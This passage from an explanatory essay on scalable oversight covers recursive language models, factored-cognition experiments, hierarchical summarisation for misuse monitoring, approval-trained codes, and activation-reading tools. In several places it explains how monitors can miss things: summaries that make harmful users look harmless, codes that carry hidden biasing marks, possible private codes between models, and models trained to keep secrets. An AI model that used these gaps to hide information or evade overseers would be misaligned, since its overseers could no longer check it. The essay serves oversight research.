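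Meta-execution could use an even simpler scheme, in which each pointer is the hash of the message it leads to. The overseer's program then needs to check only one hash per look, so the local question takes 11,111 checks. Equal pointers also guarantee equal text, which the comparison of the old and new archives requires.

If each leaf of a changing archive had only its own secret code, the untrusted computer could return last year's lease with last year's valid code, which Dwork and colleagues call a replay attack. The tree prevents this because the current top hash depends on every current leaf. However, the number of look-ups grows with the logarithm of the database's size. Dwork and colleagues prove that checkers that fix in advance which locations to read, as all known ones do, can't do much better. Such checkers can use fewer look-ups for each read by using more for each write, which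 suits an archive that agents read thousands of times between revisions.

Users who can wait can do less work with an *offline* checker, which needs a constant number of look-ups per operation on average but reports only at the end of a series of operations whether something went wrong. That would be enough for the local question, since nothing leaves the system before the final answer. Clarke and colleagues also note that programs often perform many operations on data before they export a result.

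Hash trees work well for the narrow problem of showing that a text hasn't changed. The guarantee for checkers that report faults immediately assumes that whoever controls the untrusted computer can't break the underlying cryptography. The hashes also don't show whether the text is correct. If an agent mistakenly labels a branch "no supplier contracts", the hash tree will preserve the mistake.

### Recursive language models

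Language models now process long inputs in a way that resembles meta-execution. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the whole input as a variable in a programming environment, outside the model. Their experiments test capability by comparing final answers with known correct ones. They don't test oversight, because no person has to judge the intermediate steps or work with a limited view.

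At first the model receives only the question and some facts about the input, such as its length. It writes code, the environment runs it, and the model receives a shortened version of what the code prints. The code can search the input, cut it into pieces, and call another model on each piece inside a loop. The results go into new variables, which the first model needn't read in full. The model repeats these steps until it gives a final answer, which can be a variable and so longer than anything the model could write out itself.

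The variable serves as a pointer, printing part of it is a look, and calling another model combines spawning with asking. But the code can overwrite its variables, and callers don't have to share a budget with the models they call. The views are also much larger. Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5 that one call can take about 500,000 characters. A dozen such calls would cover the contract archive, so this is a very high-bandwidth version of the scheme.

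The researchers tested the design on four tasks. In one, the model answers questions about large collections of code, and in another it needs evidence from several of 1,000 documents. In OOLONG, it has to sort thousands of short questions into categories and report on the totals. In OOLONG-Pairs, it has to list every pair of users who meet some condition, for example that both have asked about a place or a number. The table gives scores in per cent, with the average cost per task in brackets. GPT-5 wrote the code and the smaller GPT-5-mini answered the calls. A depth of 0 means no calls to other models, a depth of 1 allows calls to ordinary models, and at greater depths the called models can write code and make calls of their own.

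| System | Code | 1,000 documents | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input length (tokens) | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Repeated summarising | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| OpenCode, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive, depth 0 | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
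| Recursive, depth 1 | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| Recursive, depth 2 | 66.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.55) | 56.5 ($1.10) | 65.5 ($0.33) |
| Recursive, depth 3 | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

GPT-5 can take in 272,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, so it couldn't attempt the 1,000-document task by itself. Most of the improvement on that task comes from keeping the input outside the model. OpenCode, an ordinary coding assistant, did slightly better than the recursive system when it had the documents in a file. Calls to other models make a clear difference on OOLONG, where nearly every line needs reading, and greater depth brings a large gain on OOLONG-Pairs.

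Like the global question about conflicting clauses, OOLONG-Pairs asks for pairs, but it is easier because a model need not compare two items to find them. In one run that Zhang and colleagues describe, the called models sorted each line into a category, and a short program then listed all the pairs of matching users. This works whenever the condition depends only on labels that each item can receive separately. Deciding whether two clauses conflict usually requires reading them together, so a score of 76% on OOLONG-Pairs is little evidence of how well models would handle the 245,000 comparisons that remain after indexing the archive.

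In a successful run with 1,000 documents, GPT-5 took a different shortcut to find out who had won a beauty pageant at a festival named after a vegetable stew. It guessed likely names and keywords, searched the 8.3 million tokens for them, and found a promising article. It then had another model extract the winner's name and confirmed it with two more calls. The run cost eight cents. This method works well when one passage can settle the question, but a failed search would be weak evidence that the text doesn't contain something, because models read almost none of it.

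### Failures, and what the recursion adds

Several of the failures that Zhang and colleagues report come from poor delegation. Qwen3-Coder, the other large model they tested, sometimes called another model for every single line, so a simple task could take thousands of calls. The researchers added a warning to its instructions. In the run on pairs of users, the same model had stored its answer in a variable, but it repeated the work five times and then gave a different, wrong answer. It also made many coding errors, which spread when the models it called wrote code too. Its OOLONG score fell from 48% at depth 1 to 26% at depth 2.

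With GPT-5, the typical recursive run cost less than giving the model the whole input, but a few very long runs made the average cost higher. The paper names runaway calls as an unsolved problem. A budget like Christiano's would at least limit their cost.

In *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) repeated some of the experiments and questioned how much the recursion contributes. With Qwen3-Coder, the score on the code questions rose from 20% to 53.8% when the model could handle the input through code, and only to 59.8% when it could also call other models. With GPT-5, calls to other models lowered the score from 65.2% to 59.5%, whereas the original experiments found a small gain. There are only 50 code questions, so each difference from adding these calls amounts to two or three answers, too few to show an effect in either direction.

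They also found that recursion often made results worse when the input fitted comfortably in the model's context window, and that it helped less with long dialogues and documents than with code. A contract archive probably falls in between, since contracts have numbered clauses but also depend on distant definitions. Their system does better by generating eight programs per question and choosing among them by agreement, stated confidence and length. However, their tests leave out OOLONG-Pairs, the task on which recursion had helped most.

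Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tested recursion depth with two other models. On a simple search for a hidden number, DeepSeek v3.2 found every answer by itself in an average of 3.6 seconds. With one level of calls it scored 85% and took 89.3 seconds, and with two levels it scored 70% and took 344.5 seconds. In one of the failures, the model ignored the text and listed the "magic numbers" of nuclear physics. On OOLONG, DeepSeek scored 0% without recursion and 42.1% with it, but the 0% came from answers in the wrong format. Kimi K2 dropped from 86.6% to 60% with one level of calls and 55% with two. Wang ran each condition once on 20 examples, so the scores are rough, though the roughly hundredfold increase in time is too large to be chance.

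Other successors come closer to Christiano's design. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), each subproblem gets its own context, and only the answer returns to the parent. The paper describes what a model can see with a function Π, which turns the full record x of a computation into the visible part Π(x). It requires that

Π(Π(x)) = Π(x),

so that applying the function again reveals nothing more. For recursive models, Π returns only the subproblem in progress. The same notation could state an overseer's limit exactly, with Π returning the one message in front of her and hiding the rest of the tree.

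Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, no longer let the model write its own code. A planner combines a few fixed operations, such as splitting a text, applying a function to every piece, filtering the results and merging them. The language model reads only the small pieces at the bottom. If the input has n words, each leaf holds τ words and each split makes k parts, the depth is

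d = ⌈log_k(n/τ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For the archive, this gives log₁₀(1,000,000/100) = 4, the same four steps from the top to the leaves. The planner knows the number of calls before it starts, and the process always ends.

This system beat the ordinary recursive one in 29 of 36 comparisons and was up to 4.1 times faster, on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Weaker models gained the most accuracy, which fits the explanation that models often fail at organising the work. The results support Christiano's preference for fixed messages and bounded delegation, at least as an engineering choice. But a fixed plan also removes some of the freedom his agents have. For example, a model that reads "under Schedule 4" at the bottom of the tree can't request the schedule unless the planner allowed for that in advance.

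## Dividing a judgement among people who each see one part

Meta-execution works only if people who each see a fragment can do useful work on the whole. Ought calls the general idea *factored cognition* and tested it with human participants between 2018 and 2020. In 2021, OpenAI used a similar division of labour to train a model to summarise novels.

### Reading tests and relay programming

In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions with seven to ten participants each. In all but one session, participants answered reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Each participant saw one *workspace* at a time, a page with a single question, and usually had 90 seconds to answer it or write subquestions for others. According to a progress update by Ought (2018), questions that take one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours. On those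 figures, dividing the work made it 6 to 24 times slower. The groups solved only a few of the questions they attempted.

The 90-second limit also made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer limiting how much each participant could read and write, for example to 400 characters per workspace. It added *oracles*, participants who had all the background information and directly answered the subquestions that would reveal least about whether decomposition works. Ought judged that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", but thought the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of factored cognition.

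In *relay programming*, participants worked one after another instead of in a tree. They tried puzzles from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems that people solve by writing short programs. Each participant had ten minutes with the notes and code left by earlier participants, then passed everything on. Ninety-eight people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 problems, of which they solved four.

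Nobody can tell how many of these failures were caused by dividing the work, because some participants could not have solved the puzzles alone either. Fifteen of the problems also received fewer than five attempts, which is less than 50 minutes of work. Ought found that people did better when they spent part of their turn simplifying the problem for the next person and writing tests for finished pieces. Without such tests, a participant couldn't be confident that a stranger's code was correct. Ben Goldhaber, who ran the experiments, later wrote in a comment on *solving math problems by relay* that there wasn't much to conclude about the larger scientific question.

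### Judging film reviews one step at a time

Ought then turned from producing answers in pieces to judging experts' arguments in pieces. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes the main experiment. An Ought employee acting as the expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert built a small tree of evidence, with subclaims supporting the claim and quotations supporting each subclaim. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument.

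The judges had not read the review. One judge might see only the main claim, its subclaims and the rebuttals, and estimate how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Another might see one subclaim with its quotations. No judge saw more than about 600 characters, while a review could run to 5,000. At least four people judged each step, and the procedure accepted a claim only if every step passed. Trees averaged 4.2 steps, so if each sound step passed 90% of the time, about 64% of true claims would be accepted.

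Ought combined the estimates for a step by taking a chosen percentile and comparing it with a threshold. The table shows the results with the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping at least 80% of acceptances correct. Judges saw only the claim at depth 0 and also saw quotations at depth 1. At depth 2, the tree also had subclaims.

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
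|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

At depth 2, the best setting relied on roughly the most sceptical judge of each step. This makes sense because judges tended to believe what they read, and their average estimate was above 50% even for most false claims. But Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. With the median judge and a threshold of 75%, accuracy at depth 2 was 55%, hardly better than the 51% from rejecting every claim.

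The individual mistakes are more informative than the totals. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, Ebert called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", but he meant that they were immature adults. Ought estimates that claims like this seem more than 60% likely given the quotation alone, but less than 10% likely given the full review. The second expert often couldn't find a short quotation to correct the impression, because the evidence against it was spread over the whole review.

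In another case, the subclaims established that a reviewer was glad a banned film was spreading and that the film was political, but not that he was glad its *political* message was spreading. In fact, he admired its artistic take on history. The judges overlooked the gap, and the second expert, who could only quote the review, had nothing to quote because the review didn't discuss the point. True claims failed for a related reason. A paragraph could convey that a film was good even though no single sentence in it did, which resembles the problem of tacit knowledge in Dai's translation example.

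Ought concluded that divided judges can tell some valid arguments from invalid ones, but that the method is brittle. It proposed larger trees and rebuttals in the expert's own words. Such rebuttals seem more promising than larger trees, since they would let a critic point out missing evidence. The experiment did not establish that deeper trees help, because depths 1 and 2 gave similar results and the judges of main claims at depth 2 saw somewhat more text. The experts had also chosen claims that suited small trees, so harder claims would probably have given worse results.

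### Summarising books that the supervisor has not read

In the largest trial of the idea, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, 2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise novels averaging over 100,000 words. The models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, so a fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens. The model summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, repeating this until one summary of the book remained, usually after three rounds of combining. At every step, its input also included as many of the preceding summaries at the same level as would fit.

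Human labellers supervised single steps of this process. They read the model's input for a step, which might be a passage or a set of summaries, and either wrote a summary or chose the better of two that the model had written. The model first learned to imitate the labellers' summaries. The researchers then trained a second model to predict the labellers' choices, and used its predictions as a reward for training the summariser further.

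Labellers took minutes to compare summaries of a passage, but over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, which is more than 50 times as long. In the time they spent making 100,000 judgements, they could have read and summarised at most 2,000 books.

For the final test, two labellers read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. The model's summaries were on average much worse than the human ones and often read like lists of events. Labellers reported that the model confused characters, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* left out his presidency. The six non-fiction books all ranked among the 11 best-summarised, which is mildly encouraging for using the method on an archive of contracts.

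Labellers rated whole-book summaries lower than the summaries from any individual step, partly because they had judged each step only against its direct input. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model was given only the local text and wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. A labeller at the next level, who saw that summary but not the passage, would have had to mark as accurate any summary that faithfully repeated the proposal.

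Wu and colleagues write that letting labellers consult the original might have reduced such errors. They kept the simpler design because the models had a short context and consulting the original would have meant more work for labellers. Someone who doubts an isolated fact in the final summary can still trace it down the tree to its source.

Training on the upper levels of the tree brought no clear benefit. A model trained only on the opening passages of books and the single step that combined them did about as well on whole books as one trained on every level. This could lower the cost of training, but the experiment provides little evidence about supervising the highest steps, where the inputs were often confusing and labellers agreed less.

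### How both halves of a conflict disappear

Suppose a contract in the archive requires the company to keep a wholesaler's goods in its Leeds warehouse, and an insurance policy 600,000 words later excludes goods stored in Leeds. One worker condenses the contract clause and the surrounding text to "Company stores and delivers wholesaler's goods; payment within 30 days." Another condenses the policy to "Policy covers stored goods against fire and theft, with exclusions." Both summaries are accurate, and a labeller who compared each with the 100 words it condenses would rate both highly. But neither mentions Leeds, so nobody working only from the summaries can notice the conflict.

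These workers condense 100 words into ten, the upper end of the compression that Wu and colleagues aimed for. If each agent above them reads ten such summaries and also writes ten words, a detail must survive four rounds of condensing to reach the top. About 90% of all pairs of passages lie in different main branches of the tree, so they meet only at the top. If two such passages contain conflicting details, and each detail has a 50% chance of surviving a round, both would reach the top in one case out of 256. With a 10% chance, that falls to one in 100 million.

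Workers leave out what seems unimportant, and the name of a warehouse seems unimportant to anyone who hasn't read the other clause. Wu and colleagues describe the same problem with mystery novels, in which an early detail turns out to matter much later. They also mention small signs of growing love or resentment that are each too minor for a chapter summary but together form a main theme of the book.

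### Which qualities survive division

A quality can still be judged after the object is divided if each worker can write a short report without knowing what the other parts contain, and the reports together are enough to judge it. It may take some thought to work out what the reports should contain. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding the second-smallest number in a long list. If one part contains 3 and 5 and another contains 8 and 9, asking each worker for the smallest number returns 3 and 8, which leaves out the answer, 5. The *planner*, a model that writes the workers' instructions, should instead ask each worker for the two smallest numbers.

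| Question about the archive | What each worker has to report |
|---|---|
| Does any clause let the supplier cancel? | Yes or no, with a pointer |
| How many clauses set a late-payment fee? | One number |
| Which notice period is the second shortest? | The two shortest periods |
| Do any two clauses conflict? | Almost every duty, permission and exclusion |
| Is a supplier losing patience with the company? | Many small signs that mean little separately |

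The last two reports would be nearly as long as the text itself. Xu and colleagues express this kind of loss as one factor in a product. They measure how much of an ideal score a divided system keeps:

ρ(system) = ρ(task) × ρ(combining) × ρ(workers).

Here ρ(task) is the share of the ideal score that would remain if every worker sent a perfect report of the permitted kind and the best available model combined them. The other two factors measure the losses from actual combining and from workers' mistakes. If ρ(task) is 0.5 and the others are each 0.9, the system keeps about 40% of the ideal score. Perfect workers and perfect combining would raise this only to 50%. The paper calls this the "silo effect".

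In experiments by Xu and colleagues with models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, single models became less accurate as texts grew towards 128,000 tokens, and weaker models that read pieces often outperformed a stronger one that read everything. They also prove that dividing the text works better for long enough texts if a single model's loss grows faster than linearly with length and the loss per piece stays bounded. The first condition is an assumption about models, and the length at which division starts to work better will differ for newer ones. The loss is the negative logarithm of the retained score, ρ, so when the loss grows linearly with length, the score shrinks exponentially, and a divided system can outperform a single model and still perform badly.

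### Looking for misuse in summaries of summaries

Anthropic uses this structure to look for patterns in how people use its Claude models. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes a system for monitoring use of Claude's ability to operate a computer. A request to click a button could come from someone testing a website or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier that judges each request separately can't distinguish these two cases.

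The system first condenses each interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into a few hundred tokens describing what the user wanted and what happened. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries, typically all from one user, describes the overall pattern, rates the possible harm, and cites representative interactions. The instructions describe known harms, but the model is also meant to flag others. For example, it flagged attempts to buy components for explosives, which the instructions had not specifically covered.

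Staff compared a sample of interaction summaries with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough for deciding whether harm had occurred. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the reports on users is harder to measure. Reviewers first read a report and, if they agreed that it indicated misuse, opened the cited interactions and a random sample of others. They found the reports highly reliable, but this check mainly catches false alarms, because a report that made a harmful user look harmless would give reviewers no reason to open the interactions.

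A click farm is a favourable case because its pattern repeats. If 2% of the summaries of 300 interactions were incomplete, about six would be affected, and the other 294 would still show the clicking. The conflict over the Leeds warehouse is visible only when two pieces of information are both present, so omitting either one hides it. Misuse that depends on a single unusual request, or on two requests that are harmless separately, is more like the warehouse case, because one incomplete summary could hide it.

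### Asking, re-reading and larger pieces

A worker who knows the question can keep details that a general summary would omit. Wu and colleagues tried this by adding a question to every step of the tree and telling the model to answer it or summarise whatever was relevant. The resulting top-level texts contained correct answers to 29 of 100 sampled questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. Both figures are probably too low, because some questions seemed to belong to a different book. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) likewise evaluates summaries of one aspect of a story at a time, including summaries made from passages retrieved with a query about that aspect.

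For the archive, the question "Where may the company store goods?" would bring both clauses about Leeds to the top. But someone has to think of asking it, and the question "Does anything conflict?" doesn't help the workers pick out those clauses. The overseer could ask about each of the 200 subjects in the earlier index, but running the whole tree for each one would take 2.2 million calls. Comparing clauses within each subject takes only about 255,000 calls, including those needed to build the index.

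Workers higher up can also look at the source again. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, warn that repeated merging can amplify a model's fabrications. They tested remedies with Llama 3.1 models on 151 sets of court documents and 194 recent books, all longer than 100,000 tokens. The best remedy passed important sentences from the source up with each summary. This raised the larger model's score on PRISMA, a measure that compares the facts in a summary with those in an expert's summary, from 42.2 to 45.6 on books and from 48.2 to 49.7 on court documents.

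The researchers also checked summaries of one novel by hand. The share of correct claims rose from 59.1% with ordinary merging to 72.7% with the added sentences. Those percentages fit summaries of 22 or 44 claims, so the improvement may be only three to six claims.

Passing up source sentences instead of summaries worked badly because casual dialogue and scene descriptions filled the available space. On books, one such variant scored 78.4 for agreement with the source text, the highest among the larger model's variants, but only 21.8 on PRISMA. An overseer who checked each sentence against the book would have preferred a summary that missed most of the plot. Faithfulness scores therefore need a separate check for omissions.

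This kind of re-reading also does not recover a clause that an earlier worker passed over, because each level selects its sentences from those the level below chose. To find the warehouse conflict, a worker would have to follow pointers back to the full contracts, and would first need a reason to suspect something. In *incremental updating*, which *BookAsSumQA* also describes, the model keeps one summary and revises it after reading each piece of the text. This makes the problem somewhat easier, because the model would see the exclusion in full when it read the insurance policy. Only the earlier mention of Leeds would have to stay in the summary, though possibly through thousands of revisions.

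Larger pieces let each worker compare more. When Ou and Lapata raised the limit for each merging step from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens in a variant that passed only source text upward, the smaller model's PRISMA score rose by 4.6 points on books and 2.3 on court documents, but stayed below the score of the variant that also kept summaries. Larger pieces help only modestly with finding conflicts until they become very large. If ten workers each read 100,000 words of the archive, only about a tenth of all pairs of clauses have both clauses in the same worker's share. Xu and colleagues found that workers also become less accurate as pieces grow, so they suggest trying several sizes on a few documents before choosing one.

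A model that can read the whole archive at once can look for conflicts without dividing the work, but the overseer still needs to divide it if she has to check the model's report that there are no conflicts.

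## Working with codes that no human can read

Pointers and divided judgement don't help with an opaque object such as a vector of 512 numbers. In Christiano's proposal for such objects, *approval-maximizing representations*, the overseer judges a code by what it decodes to.

### Rating what comes back

Christiano starts with a system that sees a picture and has to store a compressed version for a later day. It needs an encoder E and a decoder D. For a picture x, the code is E(x) and the reconstruction is

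x′ = D(E(x)).

The overseer looks at x and x′ but never at the code, and rates how good the reconstruction is. Her ratings define a loss L(x, x′), a number that is lower for better reconstructions. Training adjusts E and D together to reduce the loss, while a limit on the size of the code means that some information about x must be left out.

Her ratings determine what the codes leave out. A program that only minimised differences between pixels might use much of the code to record the exact position of leaves. If she cares who is in the photograph and hardly notices leaves, E and D will learn to keep the faces and fill in generic foliage. But she can be wrong about what will matter. If she rates reconstructed contracts by their prices and dates, the codes will drop the name of a warehouse in Leeds, even if someone later needs it.

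### Teaching an operation on codes

The system also has to compute with its codes. People can carry out an operation F on ordinary pictures, such as changing the season from winter to summer (Christiano's example). The system needs a matching operation f, which turns the code for a winter scene into the code for the same scene in summer. Nobody can demonstrate f directly, but the overseer can still teach it.

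To teach f by example, the developer takes a code z, decodes it, has someone carry out F on the picture, and encodes the result. This gives f a target to imitate:

f(z) ≈ E(F(D(z))).

To teach f by rating, the system applies it to z, and the overseer compares the decoded pictures from before and after. Her score is

L(D(z), D(f(z))),

where L is now an approval score between 0 and 1. If z decodes to a snowy street, she might give 0.9 for the same street with leaves on its trees and 0.2 for a different street in sunshine.

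The developer can train f jointly with E and D, which favours codes that are both short and easy to compute with. Decoding lets the overseer rate individual operations in a chain that is too long to judge by its outcome. Christiano concludes that the overseer "has lost nothing" by working with such codes, since she can give the same feedback as if she understood them.

### Codes built from codes

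A single compact code may take many pages of English to explain, so Christiano builds the codes up in levels. Let S be the set of texts that a person can read and understand in five seconds. A message, the kind of short text with pointers used in meta-execution, can combine up to 1,000 of these texts, and M(S) is the set of all such messages.

Suppose an agent A works with texts from S. The overseer with many copies of A, written Hᴬ, can work with messages from M(S) because she can divide the pieces among the copies. This lets her rate whether a decoded message is a good reconstruction of the original. She uses these ratings to train an encoder that compresses each message into one symbol of a new representation, S⁺, and a stronger agent, A⁺, learns to work with those symbols directly. The overseer with copies of A⁺ can then handle messages of up to 1,000 symbols from S⁺, which lets her train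 a denser representation, S⁺⁺, and an agent A⁺⁺, and so on.

| Representation | English texts in one fully unpacked symbol | Time to read them all |
|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 5 seconds |
| S⁺ | up to 1,000 | 83 minutes |
| S⁺⁺ | up to 1,000,000 | 58 days without sleep |
| S⁺⁺⁺ | up to 1,000,000,000 | 158 years without sleep |

At 200 words a minute, a person reads about 17 words in five seconds. The whole contract archive contains about 60,000 passages of that length, so it would fit into a single symbol of S⁺⁺.

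The overseer can't unpack that symbol completely, so she unpacks it by one level, into a message over S⁺, and asks copies of A⁺ about the parts. Her judgement of A⁺⁺ is therefore only as good as A⁺. If A⁺ consistently misreads symbols for options to renew a contract, she will approve an encoder that misrepresents them. She can check by following a few random paths down to English. Reading 100 of the million texts takes about eight minutes and might reveal a common fault, but would almost certainly miss a rare one. Christiano calls it "completely unclear" whether the proposal is realistic, and claims only to have found no philosophical obstacle to it.

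### What the overseer's ratings can miss

The claim that the overseer loses nothing depends on the decoder. Both formulas for teaching f use the code z only through D(z), so if two codes decode to the same thing, her feedback can't distinguish them. There may be many such codes. A vector of 512 numbers, stored with 16 bits each, has 8,192 bits. A typical 100-word description has about 500 bits, at five per word, so each description would stand for 2⁷⁶⁹² different vectors on average. Most of the differences between those vectors may be meaningless, but her ratings don't guarantee that.

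Suppose the decoder describes the code for a lease as "Leeds warehouse, five years, £40,000 a year" and omits the tenant's right to leave after two years. When the system first stores the lease, the overseer can compare the description with the original and notice the omission. When a later operation updates the rent, she sees only the descriptions from before and after, so the operation could also delete the right to leave without affecting her rating.

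Teaching by example has the opposite fault. The target E(F(D(z))) is computed from the decoded description, so an operation that imitated it perfectly would discard everything the decoder omits. A system that learned to update rents this way would lose the tenant's right to leave, even if the original code contained it.

The code can also carry information that the decoder never shows. One operation might mark a supplier's contracts in a way that leads a later operation to recommend renewing them. The overseer would see an accurate summary of each contract, followed by reasonable advice to renew, and approve both. To notice the bias, she would have to compare many recommendations. Training can produce such a mark without anyone planning it, if the mark raises later ratings. The risk is smaller if each operation is trained only on the rating of its own result, because training then doesn't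 reward it for influencing later operations.

Running the round trip in reverse gives a partial test. If the system translates a code into words and back and recovers the same code, the words must have contained enough information to identify it. In Christiano's notation, E(D(z)) should be close to z. Some current systems apply this test to real models.

### Codes shaped by approval and codes translated afterwards

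In Christiano's scheme, the overseer's approval shapes the codes while the system is learning them. Present systems mostly start from a finished language model and train a second model, a translator, to describe its *activations*, the vectors it computes at each position in a text and at each *layer*, or successive stage of processing. The overseer can read the translator's descriptions, but the first model isn't rewarded for storing the right things. This helps with honesty, because training that never depended on the translator gave the model no incentive to deceive it. That benefit disappears if developers start to train the model on the translator's reports.

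*LatentRAG* (2026) describes a search system that produces its intermediate thoughts and search queries as vectors instead of sentences. During training, the model must also reconstruct the corresponding sentences from those vectors, which encourages it to use codes that can be decoded. Each reconstruction is compared with a fixed sentence, and no person rates it. The method made the system much more efficient with little or no loss of performance, which suggests that codes can be decodable without making a system slow or less capable. But training the vectors to reproduce a particular sentence doesn't stop them from carrying other information as well.

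### Asking questions about activations

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained a language model (the decoder) to answer questions about another model's activations. They took the activations from conversations in which the target model was following an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. Because they knew the instruction, they knew the correct answers to questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and they trained the decoder to give those answers from the activations. They also used the decoder to change the target model's behaviour, by choosing a question and the answer they wanted, then adjusting the target model to make the decoder more likely to give that answer.

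The method depends on its examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a commercial language model wrote the instructions, questions and answers, and that it isn't clear how well the decoder handles other kinds of activations. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) also reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from the released code and trained model.

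Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, expanded the training to about a million examples. They added yes/no questions about texts, such as whether a review was positive, and a task that needs no labels. In that task, the model receives the activations of some tokens and predicts up to 20 tokens before or after them. They call the resulting models *activation oracles*. Training one for a model with eight billion parameters took ten hours on a single high-end graphics processor.

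They tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, the target model gives hints about a secret word but never states it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. In another, the target model follows a hidden instruction, and the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. Despite these improvements, an overseer who relied on the oracle for the secret word would be wrong about four times out of five.

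The oracle may answer correctly without having learned anything about the model's processing, by using the activations to reconstruct the text the model was reading and answering from that text. An overseer who already has the text learns nothing new from such an answer. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) introduced a test in which the target model has learned facts about invented people, such as a favourite food, and then reads only a name. Decoders trained in the style of LatentQA did not perform statistically significantly better than chance.

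In Karvonen and colleagues' own version of this test, training raised the share of correct answers from about 5% to about 14% with openly available models. With Claude Haiku 3.5, the share was 35%. So the oracles recover some information that isn't in the text. It is hard to tell how much they miss, because the target models themselves answered over 80% of open questions correctly but did little better than chance on yes/no versions of the same questions. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists text reconstruction as a difficulty in evaluating oracles, and suggests training on better conversations and using input from several layers at once.

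The oracles also guess when they lack the information to answer, because nobody trained them to express uncertainty, and a question can influence the guess. Anthropic researchers asked one of their own oracles why a model had given a particular answer to a question about bypassing electronic locks, and it produced an invented account of how users choose memorable brand names. Rewording questions changed their oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points.

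*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a method meant to make the basis of an answer visible. An encoder reduces the activations to a short list of active *concepts*, and a decoder predicts the following text from that list. The training data is ordinary web pages, so nobody has to label what the activations mean. Whatever the decoder reports must pass through the list, so an overseer can inspect the concepts behind an answer, though she still has to trust the labels people give those concepts.

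### Rebuilding an activation from its description

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a *natural language autoencoder*, in which one model describes an activation in English and another rebuilds the activation from the description alone. The round trip is reversed, with readable text in the middle and the unreadable code at both ends. This method needs no questions, and the distance between the original and rebuilt vectors replaces the overseer's rating.

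Both models begin as copies of the target model, though the rebuilding model keeps only the layers up to the one under study. Plain copies wrote nonsense because they had never received an activation in place of a word, so the researchers gave them some initial training. For many snippets of text, Claude Opus 4.5 listed the four or five features that a language model would probably use to predict what came next. The describing model learned to write these lists from the matching activations, and the rebuilding model learned to produce the activations from the lists.

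In the main stage of training, the describing model writes several descriptions of each activation. It gets a higher reward for those that allow a closer reconstruction, while the rebuilding model learns from its errors. A penalty keeps the wording close to the style of the original lists. The researchers measure success by the *fraction of variance explained*,

FVE = 1 − (mean of ‖h − h′‖²) / (mean of ‖h − h̄‖²),

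where h is an activation, h′ its reconstruction and h̄ the average of all activations. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The head start gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and full training on three Claude models raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. So between a fifth and two fifths of the variation never makes it through the English text.

The two models might have developed a private code in which the choice of synonyms or the order of points carried the information. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French before rebuilding the activations. Each change lowered the score only slightly. Shortening the descriptions to a few sentences lowered it much more, but shortening removes information that anyone could have read. In some early runs without the head start, the descriptions turned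 into garbled text while the score kept rising. The objective therefore doesn't ensure that descriptions stay readable, and longer training might still produce a private code.

### Descriptions that are false but useful for rebuilding

The descriptions contain many invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. According to *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, the claims written for Claude Opus 4.6 were plausible 64% of the time when they concerned the theme of a text, 28% when they named a person or thing, and 24% when they gave a detail.

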